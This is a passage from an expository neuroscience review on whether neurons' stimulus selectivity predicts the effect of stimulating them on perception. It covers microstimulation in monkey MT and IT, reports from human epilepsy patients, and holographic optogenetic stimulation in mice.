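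In this model, the current is equivalent to real motion, but the second monkey's behavior doesn't match that perfectly. That monkey's response times implied a smaller effect than its choices did, and it answered slightly faster with the current than without it even when the effective evidence was equally strong. The current may also have activated some neurons that preferred the null direction, adding noise that would make the totals reach the threshold sooner.

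### Why about half the sites did nothing

All 62 sites in the 1990 experiment had consistent direction tuning, yet stimulating about half of them had no detectable effect. In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) found a possible reason in the neurons' tuning to *binocular disparity*, which was irrelevant to the task. Binocular disparity is the small difference between the positions of an object's image in the two eyes, which the brain uses to judge depth. Most MT neurons are tuned to it as well as to direction, but patches of MT with strong disparity tuning alternate with patches where it is weak.

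DeAngelis and Newsome tested 102 sites in three monkeys with a current of 20 microamperes. They graded direction selectivity by hand from 1 to 3 and accepted a site only in the middle of a stretch of at least 300 micrometres where every grade was 3 and the preferred direction varied by no more than 45 degrees. Disparity tuning played no part in the choice of sites. They measured it with an index,

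$$\text{disparity tuning index} = \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\text{spontaneous}}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the responses to the best and worst disparities and $R_{\text{spontaneous}}$ is the activity with nothing on the screen. A site that responds equally at every depth scores 0. A site that falls silent, apart from its spontaneous activity, at its worst depth scores 1. The monkeys then judged direction as usual, with the dots at the depth that the site preferred.

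At one site with an index of 0.37, the current was worth 38.7% coherent dots. At another site in the same monkey, with an index of 0.87, it had no significant effect. The same pattern held across all the sites in two of the three monkeys:

| Monkey | Sites | Correlation between disparity tuning and the effect of the current | Average coherence threshold without current |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 38 | −0.69 | 21.5% |
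| T | 36 | −0.52 | 22.8% |
| R | 28 | −0.025 | 16.1% |

In monkeys S and T, the current almost always had a significant effect when the index was below 0.5 and much less often when it was above. Differences in disparity tuning accounted for 48% of the variation in the size of the effect in monkey S and 27% in monkey T. In monkey R they accounted for almost none, and many strongly disparity-tuned sites had clear effects. The experimenters in 1990 did not measure disparity tuning, so some of their ineffective sites may have been strongly tuned for disparity. The experimenters also showed all the dots at zero disparity, which many such sites would not have preferred.

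DeAngelis and Newsome found little evidence for a more mundane explanation, that disparity-tuned sites carry a poorer direction signal. In 571 separate recordings, the strength of disparity tuning had almost no correlation (0.09) with the strength of direction tuning. They used separate recordings because they had not measured full direction-tuning curves at the stimulated sites. But they found that disparity-tuned neurons at the stimulated sites did not respond more weakly, and that preferred directions nearby were no less consistent.

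Monkey T had also done a depth task, in which it judged how far away the dots were. The pattern reversed in that task, with the current having larger effects at sites with *stronger* disparity tuning (a correlation of 0.45 across 32 sites) and little or no effect at weakly tuned ones. The current could therefore influence behaviour from either kind of site, depending on what the monkey had to judge, so it does not just work badly in disparity-tuned tissue.

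Disparity-tuned and untuned patches might connect to different later stages, but then the wiring of monkey R would have to differ from that of the other two. DeAngelis and Newsome prefer the explanation that the monkeys learned different strategies. The depth of the dots changed between blocks of trials, but a monkey that relied only on untuned columns could use the same columns every time. Monkey R seems to have used whichever columns responded well to the current display, which would have given it more neurons to draw on. Consistent with this, it needed less coherence than the others to judge direction. With only three animals, though, the difference could have some other cause, and nobody had traced the outgoing connections of the two kinds of patch.

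DeAngelis and Newsome also varied the depth of the dots while stimulating the same site. At one moderately tuned site, the current had the same effect as adding 17% coherent dots when the dots appeared at the preferred depth, and no effect at a non-preferred depth. The 17% effect came back when the experimenters returned to the preferred depth. At a site with little disparity tuning, the current had a significant effect at all three depths tested. Across 65 sites, disparity tuning had a correlation of 0.37 with how much the effect depended on depth, a weaker trend than these examples suggest. Some of the scatter may come from sites near a boundary between columns with different depth preferences.

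Later stages can thus weight a column differently across tasks, animals and versions of the same display, even though the column's direction tuning stays the same. Units A and B1 in the toy system differ in the same way. However, the experiment does not show that direction selectivity is irrelevant. DeAngelis and Newsome stimulated only strongly direction-selective sites, so they could not test whether stimulating weakly selective ones would have had smaller effects. In monkey T's depth task, tuning for the quantity the monkey was judging did predict the size of the effect, although it explained only about 20% of the variation.

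### Other judgements and eye movements

Tuned neurons also had no detectable influence on one kind of depth judgement. In work that Cicmil and Krug review, stimulating disparity-tuned sites in MT biased a coarse judgement, in which monkeys decided whether noisy dots were nearer or further than the point they were looking at. It did not bias a fine judgement of whether a patch was slightly nearer or further than its surroundings, even though some of the neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance. Most MT neurons signal depth relative to the point of gaze rather than to neighbouring surfaces, which may be why the monkeys did not use them for the fine task.

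Cicmil and Krug give a similar example from the dorsal part of the medial superior temporal area, a neighbour of MT. Neurons there respond both to the visual pattern that self-motion creates and to signals from the balance organs. Stimulation biased the monkeys' judgements of their heading when they relied on vision but not when they relied on balance. Balance tuning at the stimulated sites was generally weak, so the lack of an effect is less surprising here than the result for fine depth. Cicmil and Krug warn that researchers publish negative results less often, so the literature probably overstates how reliably stimulating tuned sites affects judgements.

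In displays of a rotating cylinder made of dots, the dots on the front and back surfaces move in opposite directions, and disparity shows which surface is in front and therefore which way the cylinder turns. *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* describes a site that preferred anticlockwise rotation, where the current biased choices as much as an added disparity of 0.023 degrees would have. When the monkey could earn a large reward, the effect of the same current was equivalent to 0.019 degrees, about 30% less than the 0.027 degrees with a small reward.

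MT activity also guides eye movements that follow moving objects. Groh, Born and Newsome (1997), in *How is a sensory map read Out*, used microstimulation to alter the velocity signal in MT and compared several rules the brain might use to extract a target's velocity from it. They examined smooth pursuit, in which the eyes track a moving target, and saccades, the quick jumps that bring the eyes to it. In other experiments, monkeys could report any direction of motion instead of choosing between two. Neurons with widely different preferred directions jointly influenced their answers, which would not happen if the most active column alone determined the answer.

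### Which neurons the current activates

Newsome and colleagues relied on 1968 measurements by Stoney and colleagues, which implied that 10 microamperes directly activates neurons within about 85 micrometres. A sphere of that radius would contain fewer than 400 neurons, even at the high density of V1. To keep the current within a column, they stimulated only where the preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres of the electrode's path. But an electrode samples tissue along a single line, so they could not tell how the preference changed 50 micrometres to either side. They accepted that the current had almost certainly reached other columns in some experiments.

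By contrast, Histed and colleagues (2009) reported that the current activated a sparse set of cells scattered through the tissue, and that a stronger current made more cells fire within roughly the same volume. In *Stoney vs Histed*, Kumaravelu and colleagues (2022) simulated a column of cortex with realistically shaped neurons and concluded that both findings could be right. In their simulations, the region where impulses started grew with the current, as Stoney and colleagues would have expected. The volume that contained the active cell bodies stayed about the same while more of the cells inside it fired, in agreement with Histed and colleagues.

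Moving the electrode by 250 micrometres can reverse the bias. If the active cells are scattered, one explanation is that the cells activated from each site have similar preferences. Newsome and colleagues point out that in V1, columns that prefer the same orientation are connected. If the same is true of direction columns in MT, a current in a column that prefers upward motion would mostly recruit other neurons with that preference. The reversal shows that the net preference of the active cells matched that of the site, but it does not show where all those cells were.

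The strength of the current also matters. Cicmil and Krug report that raising it to 80 microamperes removed the directional bias and made the monkeys worse at the task overall. By the rule of thumb given earlier, that current directly activates neurons up to 249 micrometres away, about the distance between the two sites with opposite effects, so it would add activity for conflicting directions at once. DeAngelis and Newsome used a current and pulse rate well below the levels known to flatten the psychometric curve, because a flatter curve means that the monkey distinguishes the two directions less well. If stimulating a site has no effect, later stages may not use its neurons, or the current may have activated cells whose effects cancelled out. It is hard to tell which without knowing what the current activated.

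These uncertainties limit the claim that activity in a single MT column is sufficient to bias a judgement of motion. The cells that caused the bias may have included neurons in other columns or, as Newsome and colleagues acknowledge, in other visual areas. A safer claim is that activity in the whole population recruited by the current is sufficient. Newsome and colleagues also chose a display that strongly drives direction-selective MT neurons and gives other mechanisms as little information as possible, so the same neurons could matter much less when an animal sees motion in an ordinary scene.

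## Stimulating face-selective and other category-selective sites

The MT experiments left open whether stimulating weakly selective sites would have smaller effects. This can be tested in IT, which contains both dense clusters of face neurons and tissue with little preference for faces. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, stimulated 86 sites across both kinds of tissue.

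### Faces hidden in noise

Two macaques judged whether a picture showed a face. Each picture appeared for 54 milliseconds behind visual noise, and the monkey then answered by looking at one of two targets, "face" or "non-face". The amount of noise varied, so some trials were easy and others close to guesswork. The non-face pictures included bodies seen from behind, and the face pictures included masks and sculptures, so the monkeys could not succeed by separating living things from objects.

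The experimenters measured *d′* for faces against other objects at each site. It was above 1 at 31 sites, which they called face-selective, and lower at the other 55. They then applied a 50-microampere current for 50 milliseconds in one of three time windows after the picture appeared. IT neurons normally start to respond in the second window.

The current shifted choices towards "face" in at least one window at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites. It did so at only one of the other 55, where *d′* was 0.94, just under the cut-off. It never produced a significant shift towards "non-face". The size of the shift also increased with the site's selectivity:

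| Time of current after picture onset | Correlation between *d′* and shift towards "face" |
|---|---|
| 0–50 ms | 0.15 (not significant) |
| 50–100 ms | 0.64 |
| 100–150 ms | 0.54 |

In the middle window, selectivity therefore accounted for about 41% of the variation in the effect of stimulation. A monkey that answered "face" merely because it noticed the current should have done so in every window and at every site.

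Afraz and colleagues also recorded from points up to half a millimetre on either side of the electrode tip, and stimulation had a much larger effect where those neighbours preferred faces too. In the middle window, the neighbours' average *d′* had a correlation of 0.49 with the shift. By the rule of thumb given earlier, 50 microamperes directly activates neurons within about 0.2 millimetres. Highly selective sites may have had strong effects partly because they lay in large clusters, where most of the activated cells preferred faces.

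The absence of shifts towards "non-face" is hard to interpret because that answer covered everything from bodies to tools. No answer specifically matched the preference of a site that favoured hands, for example. A fairer test would offer two answers that each match the preference of some sites. *Effects of Microstimulation in the Anterior Intraparietal Area during Three-Dimensional Shape Categorization* describes such a test at eight IT sites in a monkey that judged three-dimensional shapes. Stimulation shifted choices towards the site's preferred shape by 12% on average. When the experimenters signed selectivity and shift according to the shape each favoured, the correlation between the two was 0.88. But in the same monkey, stimulating the anterior intraparietal area, a region of parietal cortex, produced strong biases towards "concave" at every position tested across 4 millimetres.

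### Identical faces that look different

Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, used a task that could detect a change in how a picture looked to a monkey, which an answer of "face" does not show. As Caltech's *Altered Perceptions* describes it, the monkey saw two pictures and looked left if they were identical and right if they were different. When the experimenters stimulated a face patch during the second of two identical faces, the monkey almost always answered "different". The paper's *Reporting Checklist for Nature Neuroscience* lists the largest changes in performance as 90 percentage points. Some sessions used currents of 300 microamperes, six times as strong as in the 2006 experiment.

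The effect on faces depended on stimulating the centre of a face patch. Across 18 sessions in two monkeys, the current reduced accuracy on pairs of identical faces more when the stimulated location was more face-selective in brain scans (a correlation of −0.72 between selectivity and the change in accuracy). On pairs of different faces, the change in accuracy was more positive at more selective locations (a correlation of 0.64). In both cases, stimulating more selective locations shifted the monkeys' answers further towards "different", as expected if the current distorted the second face.

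Moeller and colleagues also found that the current had no effect on the monkeys' responses to many non-face objects. If the monkeys had answered "different" whenever they felt something odd, the current should have had the same effect whatever the picture showed. The current did affect responses to some objects, including apples, whose round shape is compatible with a face, and cartoon houses, which look somewhat like faces. For apples, citrus fruit, pots and clocks, the face selectivity of the stimulated location did not significantly predict the size of the effect, although 14 sessions are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

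More surprisingly, the current altered the perception of some objects that did not activate the stimulated patch. A patch that does not respond to an object seems unlikely to contribute much to the monkey's normal perception of it, so silencing the patch might make no difference. Adding activity could still change what the monkey sees, just as adding 10 to B1 on an object trial makes reader 1 answer "face". An effect of stimulation on how the monkey sees apples is therefore weak evidence that it normally uses face cells to recognize them.

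Caltech's account partly explains this. The objects that stimulation could alter did activate the rearmost face patch, which probably carries out an early stage of face processing. Patches further forward were more specialized. Information about apples may therefore pass through part of the face network, and stimulation elsewhere in the network could disturb it.

Moeller and colleagues also checked whether the effect depended on which face the monkey saw. In one session with each monkey, they compared 32 faces and found no significant interaction between the face's identity and the current. This fits a general distortion better than a change that only some faces would reveal, but each face appeared in relatively few trials.

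### A body patch that affected judgements of houses

In *It is not just the category*, Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022) applied the 2006 method to a body-selective patch of IT. They expected stimulation to bias choices between bodies and objects but to have little or no effect on other categories. Two monkeys sorted noisy pictures of four-legged animals and objects, looking up for an animal and down for an object. At the sites where stimulation had an effect, a current of 150 microamperes shifted choices towards "animal" in all 31 sessions. At another location in the patch, 1 millimetre away, the current had no detectable effect, although the neurons there were also body-selective.

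The same current also had puzzling effects on choices between other categories. In a task with faces and objects, it increased "face" choices by a similar amount, even though neurons at one monkey's site tended to respond less to faces than to objects. In the other monkey, it increased "house" choices in a task with houses and objects. In all these tasks, the upper target stood for the category that the monkeys chose more often during stimulation, so they might have learned to look up whenever the picture seemed to contain a body.

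To test this, Kumar and colleagues used a separate target for each of four categories: animals, faces, houses and objects. Of the animal and house targets, one was on the left and one on the right, and the sides were swapped between the two monkeys. The researchers also lowered the current to 50 microamperes. Stimulation now made monkey MG choose "animal" less often and "house" more often, and it had the opposite effect on monkey MB. In both monkeys, the category chosen more often was the one with its target on the left. The electrodes were in the right hemisphere, which mainly represents the left side of the visual scene.

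The current might then simply have pulled choices to the left, but tests with pairs of categories ruled that out as a complete explanation:

| Task | Monkey MG | Monkey MB |
|---|---|---|
| Animals or objects, animal target above | More "animal" | More "animal" |
| Animals or objects, animal target to one side | Fewer "animal" (target on right) | More "animal" (target on left) |
| Animals or houses, original sides | No effect (animals on right) | No effect (animals on left) |
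| Animals or houses, sides switched | More "animal" (animals on left) | More "animal" (animals on right) |

If the current only added evidence for a body, "animal" choices should have increased in every row. If it only shifted choices to the left, "animal" choices should have increased in MB and decreased in MG in the third row, with the reverse in the fourth. The sum of the two influences does not explain the results either. In the third row, both would have favoured "animal" in MB, but "animal" choices did not change. In the fourth, they would have opposed each other in MB, but "animal" choices increased.

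Some effects appeared even when the task included no bodies. In MG, the current increased "face" choices when the alternative was "object" and decreased them when the alternative was "house". Kumar and colleagues therefore concluded that the effect depends on the available answers and the positions of their targets, as well as on the site's category preference.

In monkey MG, a site's selectivity still helped to predict whether stimulation would have an effect, though not which answer it would favour. After switching the target sides, the experimenters tested five locations on the choice between animals and objects. Only the location in the body patch had a significant effect, and the other four lacked clear body selectivity. A general effect of the current on eye movements would not explain this difference.

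Kumar and colleagues suggest three explanations. The current might have added signals for body features to the faint picture in the noise, and a partly hidden house with body features might look more like a house than an object. It might also have excited axons passing through from a nearby face patch. Finally, the monkeys had to retrain after the targets switched sides, which may have changed how later stages used the patch's output. Null results are hard to interpret in stimulation experiments, so the two "no effect" entries in the table are weaker evidence than the reversals.

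These findings raise the question of whether the 2006 effect was specific to faces. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky tested only faces against other objects, so they could not tell whether stimulating the same sites would also have biased a choice between houses and tools. Stimulating face patches may have more specific effects than stimulating body patches, because face patches prefer faces more strongly than body patches prefer bodies. A bias towards one side, however, cannot explain the 2006 result, because the "face" target was on the same side as the stimulated hemisphere in one monkey and on the opposite side in the other.

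### What patients report

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and these patients can describe what stimulation does. Doris Tsao, who led the face-patch experiment, mentions one such case in Caltech's account. A 45-year-old man had two neighbouring electrodes over face-selective parts of the right fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the temporal lobe. When current passed between them, he told the examiner, "You just turned into somebody else." He later explained that the face had become distorted rather than turning into another intact face.

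The patient described vivid distortions of faces in seven trials with current, but not in four sham trials or in three trials at a nearby pair of electrodes. He noticed only small, vague changes when looking at a television or at words on a balloon, but the examiners tried each only once. The current did not clearly affect his ability to name famous people in photographs. He got one of five wrong with it and two of five without it. Each electrode covered about 500,000 neurons, so the experiment tested the role of a large piece of cortex.

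Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) also studied one patient in *Facephenes and rainbows*. He was a 26-year-old man, according to Discover's *Facephenes brain stimulation creates phantasmal faces*. They stimulated his fusiform face area, the best-known face-selective region in humans, while he looked at various objects. He saw illusory faces on them, including on a ball and a featureless box. Stimulating nearby sites that responded more to colour made him see rainbows. The faces and rainbows seemed to lie on top of the objects, and he reported no change in the objects themselves.

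Schalk and colleagues concluded that some regions are exclusively involved in a single mental process. They were addressing a debate about face-selective regions. Researchers can often decode information about other objects from activity in these regions, and some infer that the brain uses the regions to perceive those objects. The patient's reports count against that inference for the objects he saw, but they come from one person and from stimulation alone. A region could normally help to perceive a box even if crude stimulation there makes a person see a face.

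The monkeys' results with apples seem to conflict with this conclusion. The monkeys should answer "different" whether stimulation changed the apple's appearance or added an illusory face on top of it, so a same-or-different task cannot distinguish the two. But if stimulation always added a face, it should have affected the monkeys' answers for every object, and for many objects it had no effect. The experiments also differed in species, electrodes and currents, so it is unclear whether their results conflict.

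In other patients, stimulating sites that respond strongly to faces did not always affect face perception. In a study that Cicmil and Krug review, stimulating about two-thirds of face-selective sites either evoked face-related hallucinations or briefly disrupted the naming of familiar faces, while stimulating the rest did neither. They contrast this with another experiment, in which an electrode over the fusiform face area produced either no sensation or a *phosphene*, a simple spot of light. Murphey, Maunsell and colleagues (2009) found in *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas* that the chance of noticing stimulation at all depended on the area's position in the visual hierarchy.

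Pulse frequency could explain part of the disagreement. Cicmil and Krug note that earlier studies, which included reports of faces and scenes, generally used about 50 pulses per second, while more recent ones that evoked only phosphenes used 200. But the effects of stimulation can also differ between sites in a single patient. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes a man with three face-selective stimulation sites on the fusiform gyrus. Stimulating one of them distorted how he saw his own face in the mirror and a cartoon face on paper, and he also reported seeing a face with his eyes closed. Stimulating the other two sites, only 1 centimetre away, had no such effect.

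The effects of stimulation also differ between hemispheres. Of ten patients, five had electrodes over the left fusiform gyrus and five over the right. Both sides showed face-selective responses, but only stimulation on the right changed how faces looked. Stimulating strongly face-selective sites on the left produced phosphenes and other visual changes unrelated to faces. Selectivity and the effect of stimulation clearly did not match, although the left and right sites came from different patients.

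Even when stimulating a face-selective site changes how a patient sees faces, this does not show that the stimulated cells alone cause the change. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity* describes a patient in whom stimulating face-selective sites altered activity elsewhere in the face network, including in the opposite hemisphere. A perceived distortion of a face could therefore result from changes in several distant regions at once.

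### Finding images that resemble stimulation

Monkeys cannot describe an illusory face, but researchers can use a method called *perceptography* to look for a picture that the animals confuse with stimulation. Shahbazi and colleagues (2024), who developed the method, made neurons in the IT cortex of macaques sensitive to light. They trained the monkeys to report whether a pulse of light had activated the cortex while they looked at a picture. On some trials without the light, a computer briefly altered the picture. A learning algorithm then searched for alterations that the monkeys tended to mistake for stimulation.

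The resulting images give an idea of what stimulation looks like to the monkey. Shahbazi and colleagues found that the apparent change depended on the picture in view as well as on the location and strength of the stimulation, so a site's preferred stimulus is not enough to predict what the animal will see. The method is limited because a monkey might confuse two otherwise different-looking events that share one noticeable feature, such as a sudden distortion.

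These experiments stimulated neurons with light but did not record from them, so it is hard to compare the images with the neurons' tuning. A newer version uses two electrode grids that can both record and stimulate, one in the middle face patch and one in central IT. The monkey looks at a generated image for one second. Halfway through, the image changes for 200 milliseconds, and on a random half of trials the experimenters also apply current during the change.

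Papale, De Luca and Roelfsema (2024) used an image-generating network to produce sequences of pictures that varied along the tuning of a site in IT, and then tested whether stimulating the site biased a monkey's perception along the sequence. They reported that the tuning predicted the influence of stimulation. The sequences are something like the opposite directions of motion in the MT task, and the experimenter doesn't have to guess that the relevant category is "face" or "body" to produce them.

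### Which preference the current adds to

All these methods assume that a site has a stable preference, but face cells change theirs shortly after a face appears. Shi and colleagues described each picture by 60 features from an image-recognition network and modelled a cell's response as a weighted sum of them:

$$r = \sum_j c_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in the picture and $c_j$ is the cell's weight for that feature. The weights define a *preferred axis*, the direction in which changing a picture makes the cell fire more.

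When the monkeys looked at non-face objects, the axis pointed towards faces for the entire response, so the more face-like an object was, the more the cells fired. When they looked at faces, the axis pointed the same way at first. About 100 milliseconds after the face appeared, it changed across the population in less than 20 milliseconds. Along the main features that distinguish faces from objects, it reversed in 62% of cells in the face patch ML and 57% in AM, where the change came slightly later. The cells also became sensitive to finer differences between individual faces. A decoder trained to reconstruct faces from the early responses failed completely on the later ones, and a decoder trained on the later responses also failed on the early ones.

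Suppose a picture has only two features, how face-like it is and how far apart the eyes are. If the early axis is (1, 0), extra spikes signal a more face-like picture. If the axis later becomes (−0.5, 1), the same extra spikes signal a less face-like picture with wider-set eyes. The effect of the current then depends on its timing and on which of the two codes later stages apply.

The change falls roughly between the second and third windows in the 2006 experiment. Current in the third window still favoured the answer "face", with only a slightly lower correlation with selectivity. If later stages used only the new code after 100 milliseconds, one might expect this current to change which face the monkey saw instead of favouring "face". Shi and colleagues saw the change only in response to faces, which may explain the result. When a picture showed an object, the cells would have kept the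 early code, and extra spikes would have counted as evidence for a face in both windows. Later stages might also use the total activity of a face patch to detect faces, whatever its individual cells encode.

The same-or-different results are also consistent with this account. Two identical faces would both trigger the change in code, so current during the second could alter the features that identify it. But the usual trains of pulses lasted 200 milliseconds and would have added spikes under both codes. Even a 50-millisecond train, which started 75 milliseconds after the picture appeared, overlapped the change. The current might also have disturbed the change itself, which Shi and colleagues attribute to interactions between neurons within the patch.

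These explanations rest only on recordings, so they still need to be tested with stimulation. One could apply very brief currents before or after the change in code while a monkey either detects faces or tells them apart. If later stages follow the change, early current should mainly bias detection, and late current should mainly alter judgments of identity. A *d′* for faces against objects would then predict the effect on detection better than the effect on identity.

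## Stimulating individually chosen neurons in mice

The experiments on monkeys relied on neurons with similar preferences being close together, so that a current could activate mostly one kind. In the primary visual cortex of mice, however, neurons that prefer different orientations of a stripe or edge are mixed together, in what *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* describes as a "salt and pepper" distribution. Experimenters therefore have to choose neurons individually. They can then compare selective neurons with an equal number of unselective ones from the same patch of cortex.

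### Driving chosen neurons with light

The method requires neurons to make two foreign proteins. One glows more brightly when the neuron fires, and the other, an *opsin*, makes the neuron fire when light hits it. The experimenter uses one laser to read activity and a second to change it. Both lasers work by *two-photon excitation*, in which a protein molecule responds only if it absorbs two photons at almost the same time, which rarely happens outside the focus of the beam. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application* describes how a liquid-crystal device shapes the second beam into a hologram, with one spot of light for each chosen neuron. Each spot then spirals over its cell body.

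*The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* follows a typical sequence. The experimenters first tested each neuron's response to the laser and adjusted the power accordingly. They then showed moving stripes to the mouse, measured each neuron's orientation tuning during the session, and selected groups with the tuning they wanted. Finally, they stimulated these groups and recorded the effect on the surrounding cells.

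The targeting is precise. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues, 2020), a neuron's response fell by half when the light was off target by 5 micrometres sideways or 20 in depth. But targeted neurons do not always fire, and on average the number of activated neurons was less than half the number of targets.

### One neuron at a time

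Experimenters had already stimulated single neurons in rats, with a fine electrode placed right beside the cell. They worked in the *barrel cortex*, the region that receives signals from the whiskers. As *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* explains, the rats first learned to lick when they detected a train of ordinary microstimulation pulses. Once the rats could report small currents, the experimenters mixed in trials in which the electrode made only one neuron fire.

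The rats licked more often on these trials than on trials without stimulation, but on average stimulation induced a response on only about 5% of trials. Stimulating excitatory neurons had weak effects, while stimulating neurons that were probably inhibitory had stronger and more variable ones. The study compared types of cell rather than neurons with different tuning. In the part of the thalamus that relays whisker signals to the cortex, Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) found no difference between single-cell stimulation and no stimulation.

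A later experiment did relate the effect to how neurons respond to touch. In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Borst and Houweling (2018) stimulated single neurons while rats tried to detect a barely noticeable whisker movement. Stimulating most excitatory neurons made no difference, but a few deep-layer neurons that were highly sensitive to whisker movement had a surprisingly strong effect on detection. Each test stimulated only one neuron, so the number of cells stimulated cannot explain the difference.

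This is some of the best evidence that a neuron's response predicts its causal importance, but it comes from a small subset of cells. Their depth could also have contributed to the effect, because deep neurons provide much of the cortex's output. Sensitivity to touch is also not quite selectivity, since a highly sensitive neuron might respond equally to every whisker.

### How many neurons a mouse can detect

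Dalgleish and colleagues trained mice to lick whenever light activated neurons in their barrel cortex. No whisker moved, so the light was the only thing to detect. The mice started with an LED that activated many neurons at once, and the experimenters lowered its power over several sessions. They then switched to holographic stimulation of 200 chosen neurons, and finally tested groups of 5 to 200.

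Detection rose steeply with the number of neurons that actually fired. On average across 11 sessions in six mice, the fitted curves reached 10% of their range at about 14 neurons, 50% at about 22 and 90% at about 37. Each neuron fired about 10 times, so the 10% threshold corresponds to roughly 140 spikes.

The experimenters chose neurons by how strongly they expressed the opsin, not by their tuning. The result therefore shows how few neurons can be enough for detection, but not whether tuned neurons are more effective than others. A comparison of tuned and untuned neurons must activate the same number of each, because near the middle of the curve, each extra neuron raised the probability of a lick by about 5 percentage points. If five more neurons fired in the tuned group than in the untuned one, detection could differ by about 25 percentage points even if tuning had no effect.

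Dalgleish and colleagues also found that activating more target neurons suppressed more of the neighbouring neurons. The number of active targets predicted the mice's licks well, but activity in the neighbours predicted them poorly or not at all. Calcium signals are too slow, however, to show whether the neighbours' activity came before the lick or resulted from it.

### What training on stimulation can change

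An animal that earns rewards for detecting stimulation may learn to use neurons that it would otherwise ignore. In the toy system, unit A fires to faces but has a weight of 0. Suppose an experimenter repeatedly stimulates A and rewards the answer "face". Learning could raise A's weight to 1. Adding 10 to A would then be sufficient to make reader 1 answer "face", although A played no part in recognizing faces before the training. The same could happen to a unit with no preference.

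Training can make animals much more sensitive to stimulation of the cortex. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites an experiment in which monkeys learned to detect microstimulation of visual cortex. Over a few thousand trials, the current they needed fell from about 50 microamperes to 5. In *Learning in a sensory cortical microstimulation task*, mice learned to lick right for many pulses of light to the cortex and left for few. On trials with the same number of pulses, some neurons were more active when the mouse licked right, as we would expect if the mice judged the total amount of activity.

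Dalgleish and colleagues found that mice kept improving after the initial training. Across two sessions, their detection of small groups of stimulated neurons rose from 17% to 28% of trials. They improved by a similar amount whether the second session used the same neurons (12 percentage points) or different ones (9 points), although only five mice were tested with different neurons. The mice seem to have become better at noticing extra activity in that part of cortex, whichever cells produced it.

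For this reason, *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III* cautions that stimulation may create perceptions through pathways that the animal does not normally use. One safeguard is to train the animal only on real stimuli and never reward responses to light. Gauld, Packer and colleagues (2024), in *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, did this with mice that had learned to report which side's whiskers had moved. When an LED flashed on the barrel cortex, the mice tended to report movement of the whiskers on the opposite side of the face, which mainly drive that hemisphere. Some mice had learned to report a whisker movement by licking on the same side and others by licking on the other side. The light produced the lick that matched each group's training, so it seems to have imitated a touch rather than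 triggered a particular movement.

Another safeguard is to train mice with light and test them with pictures. *Causal role for sleep-dependent reactivation of learning-activated sensory ensembles* showed mice stripes of one orientation and used a genetic method to make the neurons that responded sensitive to light. It later used light to activate these neurons as a warning of a foot shock. When the mice then saw stripes, they froze more to the original orientation than to a different one. The shocks had never accompanied either orientation, so the mice must have transferred what they learned from the light to the matching stripes. This is good evidence that the neurons' tuning mattered, although the method tags neurons throughout the region instead of a chosen few.

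### Replaying the response to a picture

Marshel and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, stimulated neurons in visual cortex that preferred one of two orientations. The mice had learned to lick for one orientation and hold back for the other. According to Stanford's account, stimulating the neurons that preferred vertical stripes made the mice lick, and stimulating those that preferred horizontal stripes did not. Science News Explores' *Lasers make mice hallucinate* reports that stimulating about 20 neurons worked even in total darkness.

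A mouse that licked whenever it noticed any stimulation should have licked for both patterns. The difference in licking therefore suggests that the neurons' preferred orientation influenced the mouse's response. But a mouse also doesn't lick when it perceives nothing, so the horizontal pattern may have had no effect. Testing whether selectivity predicts causal importance would also require stimulating a third group of the same number of neurons with no clear orientation preference.

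Marshel and colleagues chose neurons for their orientation preference in the upper layers of cortex (layer 2/3) and in the deeper layer 5. Smaller groups in layer 5 were as effective as larger groups in layer 2/3. A neuron's contribution therefore depended on its layer as well as its preference, which limits how well tuning alone can predict it.

The stimulated neurons also recruited many others with related tuning. The New York Times (2019) reports that as few as two neurons could trigger the lick, with thousands of others following. The difference between these two neurons and the 14 that Dalgleish and colleagues needed is very weak evidence that tuned neurons are more powerful, because the experiments used different brain areas, tasks and opsins.

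Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, tested neurons both inside and outside a task-related group. Mice licked for stripes of one orientation ("Go") and withheld licking for perpendicular stripes ("No-Go"). The experimenters scored performance as the percentage of Go trials with a lick minus the same percentage for No-Go trials. They identified an *ensemble* of about 14 neurons that tended to fire together when the Go stripes appeared.

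They first activated 6 to 13 neurons outside this ensemble while the mouse looked at Go stripes. Performance fell from 81.5% to 66.8% in six mice, and the mice licked later. In a second experiment, they lowered the contrast of the stripes to make the task harder, and activating as few as two neurons from the Go ensemble improved performance. Activating two of these neurons could also make a mouse lick with no stripes on the screen, provided the rest of the ensemble became active too.

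The two experiments differed in the number of neurons stimulated and in the contrast of the stripes, so they are not a direct comparison between relevant and irrelevant neurons. Contrast alone can reverse the effect of stimulation. In *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* (2024), activating neurons with shared tuning helped mice detect low-contrast patterns but made them worse at detecting high-contrast ones, and only when the mice were engaged in the task. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues might therefore have seen some disruption at the higher contrast even if they had stimulated Go neurons.

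They used a statistical model to choose the two neurons, picking cells whose activity predicted the stimulus and that had strong functional connections to the rest of the ensemble. If such cells are especially effective, it may be because of their connections, and equally selective cells with weaker connections might have much less effect.

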